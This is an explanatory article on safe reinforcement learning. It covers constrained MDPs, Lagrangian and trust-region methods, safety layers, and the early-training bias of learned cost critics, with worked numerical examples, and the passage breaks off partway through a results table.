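# Safety layers in reinforcement learning: correcting an agent's actions while its cost estimates are unreliable

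## Reinforcement learning under a cost limit, and where a safety layer sits

In reinforcement learning, a safety layer is a component between a learning agent and its environment. It receives each action the agent proposes and passes on that action, a modified version of it or a replacement. It is meant to prevent harm while the agent is still learning, especially at the start, when the agent acts almost at random. But many safety layers judge each action by a learned estimate of the harm it will cause, and those estimates are least accurate during this early period.

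In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The agent might be a small wheeled robot that must reach a target in a walled room. At each step the robot observes a state (its position, its speed, its distance from the walls), takes an action (how hard to drive each wheel) and receives a reward, a number that is higher when it gets closer to the target. The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule for choosing actions, and it usually gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total of future rewards when the robot starts in state $s$ and follows the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the robot takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. Both totals give later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Many algorithms train two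 neural networks side by side, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function. The training procedure uses the critic's estimates to decide which of the actor's choices to reinforce.

So far nothing discourages the robot from hitting walls. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward each time the robot touches one, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, this robot incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that even a weight that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't ensure that the agent stays safe during training.

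### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual remedy is to keep harm out of the reward altogether. A Markov decision process is the standard model of the loop just described, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, adds a second number that the environment returns at each step, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a cost limit $d$. For the robot, the cost is 1 on any step in which it touches a wall and 0 otherwise. The problem becomes

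$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. Many experiments drop the discount and simply add up the costs of an episode, meaning one attempt at the task from start to finish. A designer can check $d$ against the real requirement, since it stands for so many contacts per attempt. A penalty weight has no such reading.

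An algorithm can also train a cost critic, $Q_C(s,a)$, which estimates the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. It works like the ordinary critic, with costs in place of rewards.

For small problems with known dynamics, linear programming solves the constrained problem exactly. The best policy may have to choose at random between actions, for instance between a quick route that scrapes the wall and a slow one that avoids it, so that the average cost equals the limit. Individual attempts can still exceed the limit under such a policy.

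### Three kinds of limit

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares the limit on average episode cost with two stricter ones. A per-step limit requires the expected cost of every step to be at most a small number $\epsilon$: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t|s_t]\le\epsilon$ for all $t$. A state-wise limit requires the expected future cost to be at most $\delta$ at every state the agent visits: $Q_C(s_t,a_t)\le\delta$ for all $t$.

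An agent can meet a limit on average episode cost while breaking a per-step limit many times. In Ray and colleagues' benchmark experiments on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit on average episode cost is 25. Suppose a robot incurs no cost in nineteen episodes out of twenty, but in the twentieth it gets stuck and scrapes along a wall for 500 steps, at a cost of 1 per step. Its average cost is 500/20 = 25, which meets the limit exactly. Under a per-step limit that forbids contact, it commits 500 violations in that one episode. Costs are also uneven across episodes in measured training runs. On a Safety Gym task in which a car-like robot drives to a goal, *Saute RL* (2022) reports a mean episode cost of 16.75 for one well-known algorithm during training, while the costliest tenth of episodes had costs of 53 or more.

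A per-step limit implies an episode limit. If no step has an expected cost above $(1-\gamma)d$, the expected discounted sum cannot exceed $d$. But a per-step limit is awkward to enforce directly, because the robot has momentum. When the robot is heading for a wall at full speed and is too close to brake in time, the current and next steps still have a cost of 0. A check on immediate cost therefore allows every action until no action can prevent the collision.

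The state-wise limit deals with this by bounding the expected future cost at each state. With $\gamma=0.99$, a contact that is certain to happen ten steps away adds about 0.90 to that cost, far above the bound of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues used on all their tasks. They also show that if $\delta\le\epsilon\gamma^T$, no step within the next $T$ can have an expected cost above $\epsilon$, since that step alone would break the bound. For $\delta=0.1$ and $T=20$, this caps the chance of contact on any one of those steps at roughly 12%. That is much stricter than a limit on the episode average, but it doesn't rule out contact. It also depends on $Q_C$, which the agent has to learn and which can be badly wrong early in training.

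### Two ways of training a policy to respect the limit

A Lagrangian method puts a price on cost. The policy maximises $J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$, where the multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost, and after each batch of experience the algorithm resets the price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size. So $\lambda$ rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare. Suppose the untrained robot averages 60 contacts per episode against a limit of 25, with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda$ starting at zero. Each update adds 0.35. If wall contact stops paying only at a price of 2, and cost stays at 60 in the meantime, the algorithm needs six updates, and with batches of 30 episodes the robot has touched a wall on 10,800 steps by then. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive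 Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the delay in the terms of control engineering: $\lambda$ is a running sum of past violations, so it trails the cost and tends to overshoot and oscillate. Their version also reacts to the current size of the violation and to its trend, which damps the swings.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, is a trust-region method: each update may move the policy only a short distance from the current one. The algorithm measures that distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far two probability distributions differ. Within the permitted region it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most $d$, making both predictions from data that the current policy gathered. If the region holds no such policy, the update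 simply lowers cost as fast as it can. CPO comes with a guarantee for each update that starts from a policy within the limit. The new policy's expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the region and $A_{\max}$ is the largest average change in future cost, over all states, from choosing an action by the new policy instead of the old. The guarantee is weaker than it looks. With the common settings $\eta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the permitted excess is 1,400 times $A_{\max}$. Discounted costs of zero or one can never add up to more than 100, so for a limit of 25 the bound rules something out only if $A_{\max}$ is below about 0.05.

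Experiments disagree on whether CPO or Lagrangian methods keep closer to the cost limit. In the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, CPO tracked the limit closely while a Lagrangian baseline over- and under-corrected. Ray and colleagues found the opposite on eighteen Safety Gym tasks. They measured each algorithm's final excess over the limit as a fraction of the excess of an agent trained with no limit. CPO scored 0.593, and the two Lagrangian methods scored 0.026 and 0.018, though they also earned less than half of CPO's reward. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to approximation errors that harder tasks expose. Their experiments did not exactly replicate the earlier ones, because they left out a learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues had used to tighten the constraint.

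The dispute matters less at the start of training, because CPO and Lagrangian methods both update the policy only after the current policy has collected data in the environment. Every round of CPO begins by sampling trajectories. In Safety Gym, a batch for the simpler robots is 30,000 steps, and the first batch comes from the initial policy, $\pi_0$. Stooke and colleagues state the ideal as $J_C(\pi_m)\le d$ for every policy in the sequence, including $\pi_0$, but an update computed from $\pi_0$'s data comes too late to make $\pi_0$ itself meet the limit. In practice, violations continue well beyond the first batch. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested CPO and a Lagrangian method on two Safety Gym tasks and found that both broke the limit repeatedly, especially early in training.

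An obvious response is to start $\lambda$ high. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 on their simplest robot. This kept the robot within the limit but could cut reward substantially. They argue that it doesn't solve the problem in general, because once $\lambda$ has fallen, the agent may discover a new high-cost behaviour faster than $\lambda$ can rise again. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 74% fewer violations from a multiplier that estimates and cancels disturbances. Its method deliberately tolerates early violations by starting with a looser limit, set at the initial policy's cost, and tightening it smoothly towards $d$, because enforcing the real limit at once makes the updates abrupt.

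How much harm an agent must incur to learn also depends on what it does with old data. The versions of CPO and the Lagrangian method described so far are on-policy, meaning they learn only from experience that the current policy gathered and then discard it. Ray and colleagues point out that such an agent has to keep running into hazards to keep learning about them. An off-policy algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, so it learns more from each contact with a hazard. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), off-policy methods have biased value estimates, while on-policy methods give steadier updates but need more samples.

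### The loop with a safety layer

A safety layer acts inside the step, before the wheels turn. For the robot, one pass through the loop runs as follows.

1. The robot observes its state: 30 centimetres from a wall and rolling towards it.
2. The actor produces a proposed action, say full speed ahead.
3. The layer checks the proposal. It may predict a safety signal, which is a measurable quantity that must stay within a bound (here the distance to the wall), or it may ask a cost critic for the expected future cost.
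4. If the proposal passes, it goes through unchanged. If it fails, the layer alters it, perhaps to a gentle turn, or hands control to a backup policy that brakes. Whatever reaches the motors is the executed action.
5. The environment returns the next state, the reward and the cost.
6. The algorithm stores the result and, at once or at the end of a batch, updates the actor, the critics and usually the layer's own model.

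The layer can therefore stop a contact that a Lagrangian update could only penalize afterwards. It can also run on top of a Lagrangian or trust-region method, although the two then affect each other. But it needs a usable prediction at step 3, and a layer that learns its model from scratch has none at first. It also needs time to compute. The layer that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022 makes up to twenty small corrections to each action, which takes about five times as long as running the policy alone but still allows 400 decisions a second on a desktop computer.

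### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

A robot that will learn in a real room has to be safe both during and after training, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other. The average episode cost after training measures the safety of the finished policy. For safety during training, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps taken. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25 per episode, a run that respects the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025.

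As Ray and colleagues acknowledge, the cost rate can hide a bad start because a long run averages it away. If a robot has a cost of 200 in each of its first 300 episodes and 15 in each of the next 9,700, its cost rate over the whole run is about 0.021. That is within the limit, although the cost in each of the first 300 episodes was eight times what is permitted.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) splits training into thirds and measures the longest unbroken run of costly steps as a share of the episode. On a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit, a Lagrangian method finished with an average cost of 15.1, below the limit of 25. During the first third of training, though, the longest violation filled an average of 85% of an episode in the worst tenth of its batches. In the last third, that average was 24%. For CPO, it fell from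 79% to 18%. The off-policy agents showed no such steady decline, and on this task one of them rose from 61% to 97%. Comparing on-policy and off-policy agents directly is riskier, because the measure takes the worst episode in each batch, and the on-policy agents collected ten or twenty episodes per batch while the off-policy agents collected one.

Methods that intervene on actions can also violate the limit rarely at the end of training but often during it. One task in the 2022 comparison by Zhang and colleagues was to balance a pole on a cart without letting the pole swing too fast. Recovery RL, which switches to a backup policy when the proposed action looks too risky, violated the limit on 0.10% of steps at the end of training, compared with 12.89% for an agent with no safety mechanism. Over the whole of training, the rates were 16.63% for Recovery RL and 20.01% for the unprotected agent.

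## How cost estimates go wrong early in training, and how caution is built in

Many safety layers accept or reject a proposed action by comparing the cost critic's estimate, $Q_C(s,a)$, with a bound. The critic learns to make this estimate by temporal-difference learning. After each step, the algorithm has a record of the state $s$, the executed action $a$, the cost $c$ and the next state $s'$. It draws the action $a'$ that the policy would choose in $s'$ and moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

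$$Q_C(s,a)\leftarrow Q_C(s,a)+\alpha\big[\,c+\gamma\,Q_C(s',a')-Q_C(s,a)\,\big].$$

The target, $c+\gamma Q_C(s',a')$, is one observed cost plus the critic's own discounted estimate of the costs that follow. A neural network doesn't store a separate estimate for each state, so the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target over a batch of steps.

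### Where the early errors come from

An untrained network usually outputs values near zero for every state and action. Zero is the lowest possible cost, so a safety layer with a cost bound of 0.1 approves every proposed action, including moving at full speed toward a wall. Near-zero outputs do little harm in a reward critic, because equal estimates favour no action.

The first collision corrects very little of this. Suppose the robot hits the wall at the end of a ten-step run, and the algorithm replays the ten steps in order with $\alpha=0.1$. Only the tenth step has a non-zero target, so its estimate rises to 0.1 and the other nine stay at zero. The second replay also raises the ninth step's estimate. The estimate for the first step, where braking would have been easy, does not change until the tenth replay, and then by less than a billionth. Real algorithms replay each step far more often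 and can use targets that span several steps, but the increase still spreads backwards from the collision and comes last to the states where a correction would help most.

Costs are also rare, so a run without any is weak evidence of safety. If the robot touches a wall with probability $p$ on each step, independently, the chance of 1,000 steps without contact is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This is 5% when $p$ is about 0.003, so 1,000 clean steps still allow a contact rate of 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate the robot hits a wall an average of three times in a 1,000-step episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, its expected future cost is $0.003/0.01=0.3$, three times the state-wise bound of 0.1 used in the 2022 comparison of safety methods. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean steps, and more in practice because neighbouring steps resemble each other. Any single corner of the room also gets only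 a small part of the visits.

The critic then computes its targets from these poor estimates. If every target is 0.01 too low and $\gamma=0.99$, the error $e$ settles where $e=\gamma e-0.01$, which gives $e=-0.01/(1-\gamma)=-1$, as large as the cost of a collision that is sure to happen.

Meanwhile, the policy keeps changing. As the robot learns to drive faster, it approaches walls at speeds that no stored step contains, so the critic's cost estimates there are extrapolations. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that learned safety filters can confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe. Off-policy algorithms have a further difficulty because much of their data comes from policies the agent no longer follows. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe one consequence in *Enhancing Off-Policy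 Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*. The cost limit applies to a whole episode from its first state, but several off-policy algorithms check it by averaging $Q_C$ over the replay buffer, where most states come from the middle of an episode. With this shortcut, the agent's cost was far below the limit on a simulated walking robot and far above it on a swimming robot.

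Errors of this size would matter less in a reward critic. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that reward estimates can be far from the truth and still be useful if they rank the actions correctly. A cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms, because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. If the true cost is 26, the estimate 24 and the limit 25, a Lagrangian method lowers the penalty on cost when it should raise it. A safety layer makes the same kind of comparison at every step.

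### Minimising over noisy estimates

Apart from the near-zero starting estimates, the errors described so far could in principle be in either direction. Choosing actions for their low estimated cost makes the estimates for the chosen actions too low on average. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The four equally likely pairs of estimates are (12, 12), (12, 8), (8, 12) and (8, 8). The lower estimate is 12 in the first pair and 8 in the other three, so it averages 9, which is 1 below the true cost, even though each action's estimate is correct on average. If the cost limit is 9, at least one action appears to meet it in three of the four cases, although both actions exceed it.

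The general argument is short. Write the estimate for action $a$ as $Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon_a$, with errors that average zero. The smallest estimate is never larger than the estimate for any particular action, so its average is never larger than that action's true cost. This holds for every action, including the cheapest, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a\,(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon_a)\big]\;\le\;\min_a Q_C(s,a).$$

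The bias grows with the number of similar actions. With five actions of true cost 10 and the same errors, the expected minimum is 8.125, and with ten it is almost exactly 8. The bias disappears when one action is clearly better. If the true costs are 10 and 20, errors of 2 never change the choice, and the expected minimum is 10. The bias is therefore worst in states where the critic's estimates barely differ between actions, which is the case in nearly all states early in training.

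Q-learning algorithms compute each target using the best next action. For costs, this puts the minimum directly into the target, and each update then passes the underestimate on to earlier states. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that this is a main reason constrained agents violate their limits during training.

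The argument is weaker for actor-critic methods, because their target uses the action the policy chose, and the policy has moved only slightly towards low estimated cost since its last update. Some of the selection effect survives because the actor drifts towards actions whose costs are underestimated. To show that the bias persists, Gao and colleagues adapt a result from TD3, an actor-critic algorithm designed to prevent overestimated rewards. The result assumes that, on average, the critic does not overestimate the cost of the policy that an update on the true costs would produce, so it does not cover a critic with an upward bias.

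Minimisation also biases cost estimates downward only while the algorithm is trying to reduce cost. In a Lagrangian method with $\lambda=0$, the policy selects actions for reward alone. Gao and colleagues start $\lambda$ at 0.001 in their Lagrangian experiments, which suggests that in the very first updates, near-zero outputs and missing data lower the estimates more than minimisation does. Minimisation becomes important later, as $\lambda$ rises.

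Estimates can also be too high. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot under a speed limit with the weight on cost fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They found both overestimation and underestimation, depending on the weight. They also tried taking the minimum, the maximum and the average of two critics, but none of these suited all of training. Lag can also cause overestimation, because a critic that has learned from earlier, more dangerous versions of the policy will tend to overstate the cost while the policy is getting safer.

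Under ordinary training settings, measurements mostly show that cost estimates are too low. Wu and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm. At intervals they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the average with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent did poorly at staying within its cost limit. Gao and colleagues tested two on-policy methods, CPO and the damped Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues, averaging over 1,000 episodes. They also found consistent underestimation in every environment shown.

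These comparisons show the direction of the error more clearly than its cause. A critic whose estimates started near zero and have not yet risen to the true costs would produce the same curves as one with a minimisation bias, and the minimisation argument is weakest for on-policy methods. The measurement is also impractical for a robot in a real room, since each check takes 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or up to a million steps of driving.

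### Several critics instead of one

The simplest correction, borrowed from TD3, is to train two cost critics and use the higher estimate. In the example with two actions of true cost 10, the higher of two independent estimates for each action is 12 in three cases out of four and 8 otherwise. The minimum over the two actions then averages 10.25 instead of 9, a slight overestimate. The correction depends on the critics making different errors. If their errors are identical, the average is 9 again. Gao and colleagues found that twin critics reduced the underestimation on two Safety Gym tasks but did not remove it, which they attributed to correlation between the two networks.

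Larger ensembles use the disagreement between critics as a measure of ignorance. Wu and colleagues train several networks on the same data from different initial weights and replace the single estimate by

$$Q_C^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\bar Q_C(s,a)+k\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\bar Q_C$ is the average of the networks' estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $k$ sets the degree of caution. (UCB stands for upper confidence bound.) Suppose that three critics estimate the cost of a turn near the wall at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.14. Their average is 0.07 and their standard deviation 0.051. With $k=0.5$ the cautious estimate is 0.096, and the turn just passes a bound of 0.1. With $k=2$ it is 0.172 and the turn fails.

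In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, this change turned severe underestimation into overestimation and improved compliance with the limit. It also shrinks the set of policies the agent may use, because some policies that meet the true limit fail the cautious one. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same formula for agents that learn only from stored data and acknowledges the same restriction. To recover some of the excluded policies, Wu and colleagues add a penalty term that keeps the policy from oscillating. The agent then gathers data in one region, the critics' estimates there move closer together, and the margin narrows without any change to $k$.

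An ensemble gives less protection at the very start of training. When all the networks output values near zero, both the average and the standard deviation are small, so almost every action passes under the cautious estimate. Disagreement becomes informative only after training has moved the networks' outputs away from their initial values for some inputs and left them spread out for others.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues let the degree of caution change during training. Their method keeps $N$ cost critics and averages only the highest or lowest estimates. A parameter $K$ sets how many to leave out and from which end. They prove, under simplified assumptions, that the expected bias rises steadily with $K$ and, if $N$ is large enough, goes from underestimation to overestimation. The algorithm runs the current policy on a test trajectory, compares the estimates with the actual costs and adjusts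 $K$ to cancel the difference. On nine simulated robot tasks, the SAC version kept its average cost within the limit every time and earned more reward than any of five on-policy algorithms. The results don't include violations during training, and each test trajectory in a real room would expose the robot to harm.

Distributional critics deal with a different kind of uncertainty, the randomness of outcomes. They learn the whole distribution of future cost, usually as a set of quantiles, rather than just its average. A safety layer can then use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If an action has a 5% chance of a cost of 10 and otherwise has no cost, its expected cost is 0.5, but its CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is 5. Using CVaR protects against chance bad outcomes that the critic has learned about, but not against hazards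 missing from the data. The spread between critics is a better signal of those hazards.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, pool the quantiles of several critics and drop the lowest, though they acknowledge that their method doesn't effectively control cost while the critics are still unreliable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) applies CVaR across an ensemble, because a single classifier can be overconfident where data are sparse. *SEVI* (2026) trains one critic to output its own uncertainty and replaces the proposed action when either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. A designer can also build caution into the threshold. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, the filter adjusts its switching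 rule based on its recent errors.

Not every method counts uncertainty against an action. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a CVaR critic and reports that it makes exploration too cautious. It adds a separate exploration policy that uses an optimistic lower bound on cost, which makes uncertain actions more attractive. This may eventually produce better policies, but it's a poor fit for a robot that must avoid collisions from the start of training.

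### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues raise estimates only near states where the agent has already incurred a cost. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited, meaning those with a cost above zero. To save computation, a fixed random matrix compresses each state into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving distances. For every new state $s_t$, the algorithm finds the ten nearest stored states $s_i$ and computes an intrinsic cost

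$$c^I_t=\sqrt{\sum_{i}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance between the compressed versions of $s_t$ and $s_i$. If all ten neighbours coincide with the current state, the sum is 10 and the intrinsic cost is 3.16. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. After normalising these values, the algorithm adds them to the real cost in the critic's target:

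$$c+\beta\,c^I+\gamma\,Q_C(s',a').$$

A robot that has scraped a wall therefore gets higher cost estimates for approaching the same spot again, even if the ordinary critic has hardly learned from the contact.

The factor $\beta$ is meant to keep the correction from going too far. The algorithm raises $\beta$ if the critic's last estimate was below the true value and lowers it if the estimate was above. It also multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$, where $n$ counts the updates. With $\gamma=0.99$, this multiplier is 0.37 after 100 updates and below 0.01 after 460, so the extra cost fades during training.

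The true value in this rule is the optimal cost value, which is unknown during training, so Gao and colleagues substitute the discounted cost along trajectories that the current policy has just produced. This substitute describes the current policy rather than the best one, and it is very noisy when costs are rare. Suppose a policy has a one-in-fifty chance of a collision per episode. Most of its trajectories contain no cost, so the substitute is zero, any positive estimate looks too high, and $\beta$ falls. When a collision does occur, $\beta$ rises again. Gao and colleagues prove that the critic converges to the optimal value, but the proof assumes a finite problem, a lookup table and infinitely many visits to every state and action, so it has little bearing on the first few thousand steps.

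Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four Safety Gym navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. They used a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six random seeds. The baselines included the damped Lagrangian method and Saute RL, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state. The learning curves show that MICE exceeded the cost limit much less than the baselines on the navigation tasks and earned similar or higher reward. On the running tasks, its average cost stayed under the limit throughout training, though an agent could do some speeding in every episode and still meet that limit. The gap between estimated and measured cost also shrank towards zero.

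A further test helps to show that MICE does more than raise every cost estimate. Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and the agent broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3, so a larger constant evidently doesn't guarantee a safer agent.

But the memory is empty until the first violation, so MICE can't prevent the first contact with each kind of hazard. For settings such as autonomous driving, where unsafe samples are too expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data before training starts.

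### Pushing the estimates upwards

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the caution into the critic's training objective. In their setting the cost is 1 when the agent fails catastrophically, for example when a walking robot falls, and a failure ends the episode. $Q_C$ is then an estimate of the probability of failure. They train it to minimise

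$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the replay buffer, $y$ is the usual target and $w$ sets the strength of the push. The last term is ordinary temporal-difference learning. The bracket lowers the estimates of actions in the buffer and raises those of actions that the current policy would choose.

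In a lookup table the effect is easy to calculate. Let $\mu(a|s)$ be the share of action $a$ among the stored steps from state $s$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q_C(s,a)=y+w\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}-1\right).$$

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use $w=0.5$. If hard acceleration makes up 20% of the actions in the buffer and the policy now chooses it 40% of the time, the estimate for it rises by 0.5. If the policy chooses it only 10% of the time, the estimate falls by 0.25. The average over the policy's own choices can't fall below the target, so the critic is cautious overall, though not for every action. It raises estimates most for actions whose share has grown most relative to the buffer, which is sensible for a policy that is drifting away from its data.

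The formula also gives the critic the least upward correction at the start of training, when it has the least data. In the first batch, nearly all the data come from the current policy, so $\pi$ and $\mu$ almost coincide and the correction is close to zero.

A safety layer then applies the critic. It draws an action from the policy and accepts it if $Q_C(s,a)\le\epsilon$. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it executes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is $\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V_C)$, where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous batch. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\chi=0.03$, the threshold can't exceed 0.0003. If more than 3% of episodes in a batch fail, the threshold becomes negative, and no valid probability estimate can meet it. For much of early training, the layer therefore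 executes the action with the lowest of 100 noisy estimates, which tends to select an action whose risk is underestimated.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability of each new policy. With high probability it is at most

$$\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This resembles the bound for CPO. Again, $\eta$ is the size of the trust region and $A_{\max}$ is the largest average change in future cost. The new terms are $\zeta$, the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$, the average amount by which the critic overestimates. A large enough $\Delta$ cancels the last term and brings the failure probability below $\chi$.

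At the experimental settings, the required overestimate is far larger than the critic can produce. Bharadhwaj and colleagues take 2 as the upper limit for $A_{\max}$, so even without sampling error $\Delta$ has to exceed $2\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With their values of $\eta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that is 28. The critic's output represents a probability, so they cap it at 1. An overestimate of 1 would suffice only if the trust region for each policy update were about 800 times smaller. The bound explains why overestimation should help, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of the agents they trained.

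The experimental results are better than the bound would suggest. The tasks were two kinds of navigation around traps, two kinds of pushing with a robot arm, and walking with a four-legged robot. Over four random seeds, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier approaches and earned comparable or higher reward. CPO and an ensemble of 20 critics also came close to zero failures eventually, but the conservative critic did so much sooner.

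Even with $\chi=0$, the agent failed quite a few times at the beginning. Failures dropped below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the initial failures to the critic's large early errors, and they state that their guarantee doesn't hold during this period.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the upward push. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set $w$ to 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance with all three. Since a hundredfold change in the push made so little difference, much of the benefit may come from drawing actions repeatedly and keeping policy updates small.

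### Caution where the critic is uncertain

Too much pessimism also causes problems. An agent that overestimates an action's cost avoids that action and so collects no data that would lower the estimate, whereas collisions correct estimates that are too low. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* reports that heavy penalties for early violations can trap agents in poor solutions, because the agents stop exploring risky regions with high reward.

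The actor learns by following the slope of the cost estimate, the direction in which a small change of action reduces cost. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that conservative critics often inflate or flatten the estimates until this slope is too weak to use. For example, suppose three actions have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and the critic adds 0.8 to each but can't output more than 1. The estimates become 0.9, 1 and 1, so the most important difference, between the second and third actions, is lost.

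Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) varies the strength of the correction from sample to sample. For each stored state and action it computes an uncertainty score

$$u(s,a)=g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top+\kappa I\Big)^{-1}g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the critic's output with respect to the network's weights, the $g_i$ are the same gradients for the other samples in the batch, and $\kappa I$ is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. The score is high when a sample depends on the weights in a way that few other samples do, so the rest of the data says little about it. The weight of the correction is $\log(1+u)$, doubled if the estimated cost is above the batch average. A familiar, cheap action with $u=0.1$ gets a weight of 0.10, and an unfamiliar, costly one with $u=10$ gets 4.80.

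The correction, as Bethell and colleagues print it, raises the cost estimate of the stored action relative to random alternatives in the same state. The earlier conservative critic instead lowers the estimates for stored actions and raises those for the policy's actions. USC also has a refinement step that gives the most uncertain samples artificial targets, interpolated from nearby samples about which the critic is confident. This should work well where costs change gradually. But near a hazard that the agent has never met, those nearby samples may all be safe, and interpolation would then spread a low cost estimate into the dangerous region.

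The comparison used six simulated tasks. An ordinary safety critic, the conservative one and USC achieved the following average rewards and costs per episode.

| Task (cost limit) | Cost: ordinary | Cost: conservative | Cost: USC | Reward: ordinary | Reward: conservative | Reward: USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 1.02 ± 0.37 | 1.03 ± 0.39 | 0.96 ± 0.33 | 6.60 ± 0.45 | 6.56 ± 0.40 | 6.55 ± 0.39 |
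| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 5.65 ± 2.00 | 5.28 ± 1.44 | 5.05 ± 1.27 | 7.54 ± 1.38 | 8.65 ± 0.75 | 8.84 ± 0.62 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 5.96 ± 2.68 | 5.57 ± 2.63 | 6.01 ± 2.13 | 5.12 ± 1.89 | 5.48 ± 1.83 | 6.38 ± 0.62 |
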